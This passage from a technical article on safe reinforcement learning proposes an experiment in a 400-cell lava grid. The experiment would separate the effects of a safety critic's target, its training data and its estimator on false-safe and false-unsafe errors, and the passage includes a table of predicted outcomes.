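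An agent can also have fewer accidents because it does less. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded unsafe events while real robots learned to pick up blocks and open drawers. One agent had fewer early violations partly because it was slower to engage with the task. In the same experiments, pretraining an agent's task values did not by itself improve safety as much as the paper's full method did.

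### A test that would separate the causes

A cleaner experiment would vary the critic's target and its data independently, while keeping the dynamics and the recovery policy fixed. If engineers ran it in a small environment with known dynamics, such as the 400-cell lava grid that Goodall and Belardinelli used, they could calculate every action's true risk under any policy and how often that policy visits each cell.

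The engineers would first compute one backup policy and use it throughout. They would then train a task policy and filter its actions using the backup policy's exact risks. The task policy, filter and backup policy together define a fixed executed policy, so the engineers could calculate its true risks before training any critics.

Next, they would train eight critics, one for each combination of the following choices:

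- **Target:** the risk under the executed policy, or the risk under a more careful pretraining policy.
- **Data:** states that the executed policy visits, with the actions that the task policy proposes there, or states and actions from the pretraining policy.
- **Estimator:** a lookup table or a neural network.

The pretraining policy would need some randomness so that every state-action pair that matters appears at least occasionally in its data. Otherwise, the table would fail simply because training had never updated some of its entries.

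To label a recorded state-action pair, the engineers would simulate the action, follow the target policy until the episode ended, and record whether the agent failed. They could then combine either target policy with either dataset. With bootstrapping, the choice of target policy could create a new coverage problem, because that policy might choose a next action that isn't in the dataset.

Finally, each critic would check the task policy's proposals in the states the executed policy visits. The engineers would measure how many of the unsafe proposals the critic approved (false-safe errors), weighting each state by how often the executed policy visits it. They would also need to count the safe proposals it rejected (false-unsafe errors), since a critic that rejects every proposal never makes a false-safe error.

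The theory predicts the following results when there is plenty of data:

| Target and data | Lookup table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Executed policy's risk, matched data | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Executed policy's risk, mismatched data | Almost no errors, but needs more data | Errors may persist |
| Pretraining policy's risk, matched data | Errors persist | Errors persist |
| Pretraining policy's risk, mismatched data | Errors persist | Errors persist and may be more common |

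Suppose the network and the table both estimate the executed policy's risk. The network approves 4 per cent of unsafe proposals after training on matched data and 15 per cent after mismatched data, while the table approves 1 per cent in both cases. Poor coverage would then account for 11 percentage points of the network's error rate and none of the table's. If the table approved 20 per cent when it estimated the pretraining policy's risk instead, the wrong target would account for 19 points of its error rate.

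The same environment could show which errors updating a critic corrects. The task policy would start learning again, this time with each critic filtering its actions, and the engineers would test four versions of each critic. The first would stay frozen, the second would train on new data with its old target, the third would train on its old data with labels for the current executed policy, and the fourth would train on new data with new labels. If new data alone removed most of the errors, the main problem would be coverage, and if new labels alone did, it would be the target. The engineers would have to recalculate the true risks for each version, because each leads to a different executed policy.

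Researchers could then make the floor more slippery to test a change in dynamics separately. They could also keep the critic the same and use a worse backup policy, to see how many accidents depend on recovery skill.

A grid of 400 cells may be too easy for a neural network, which could learn a separate estimate for almost every cell, much as a table does. The engineers could make the test harder by giving the network camera images of the grid with varied lighting and backgrounds, and leaving some of these variations out of the pretraining data. The true risks would not change, because the images would show the same 400 cells.
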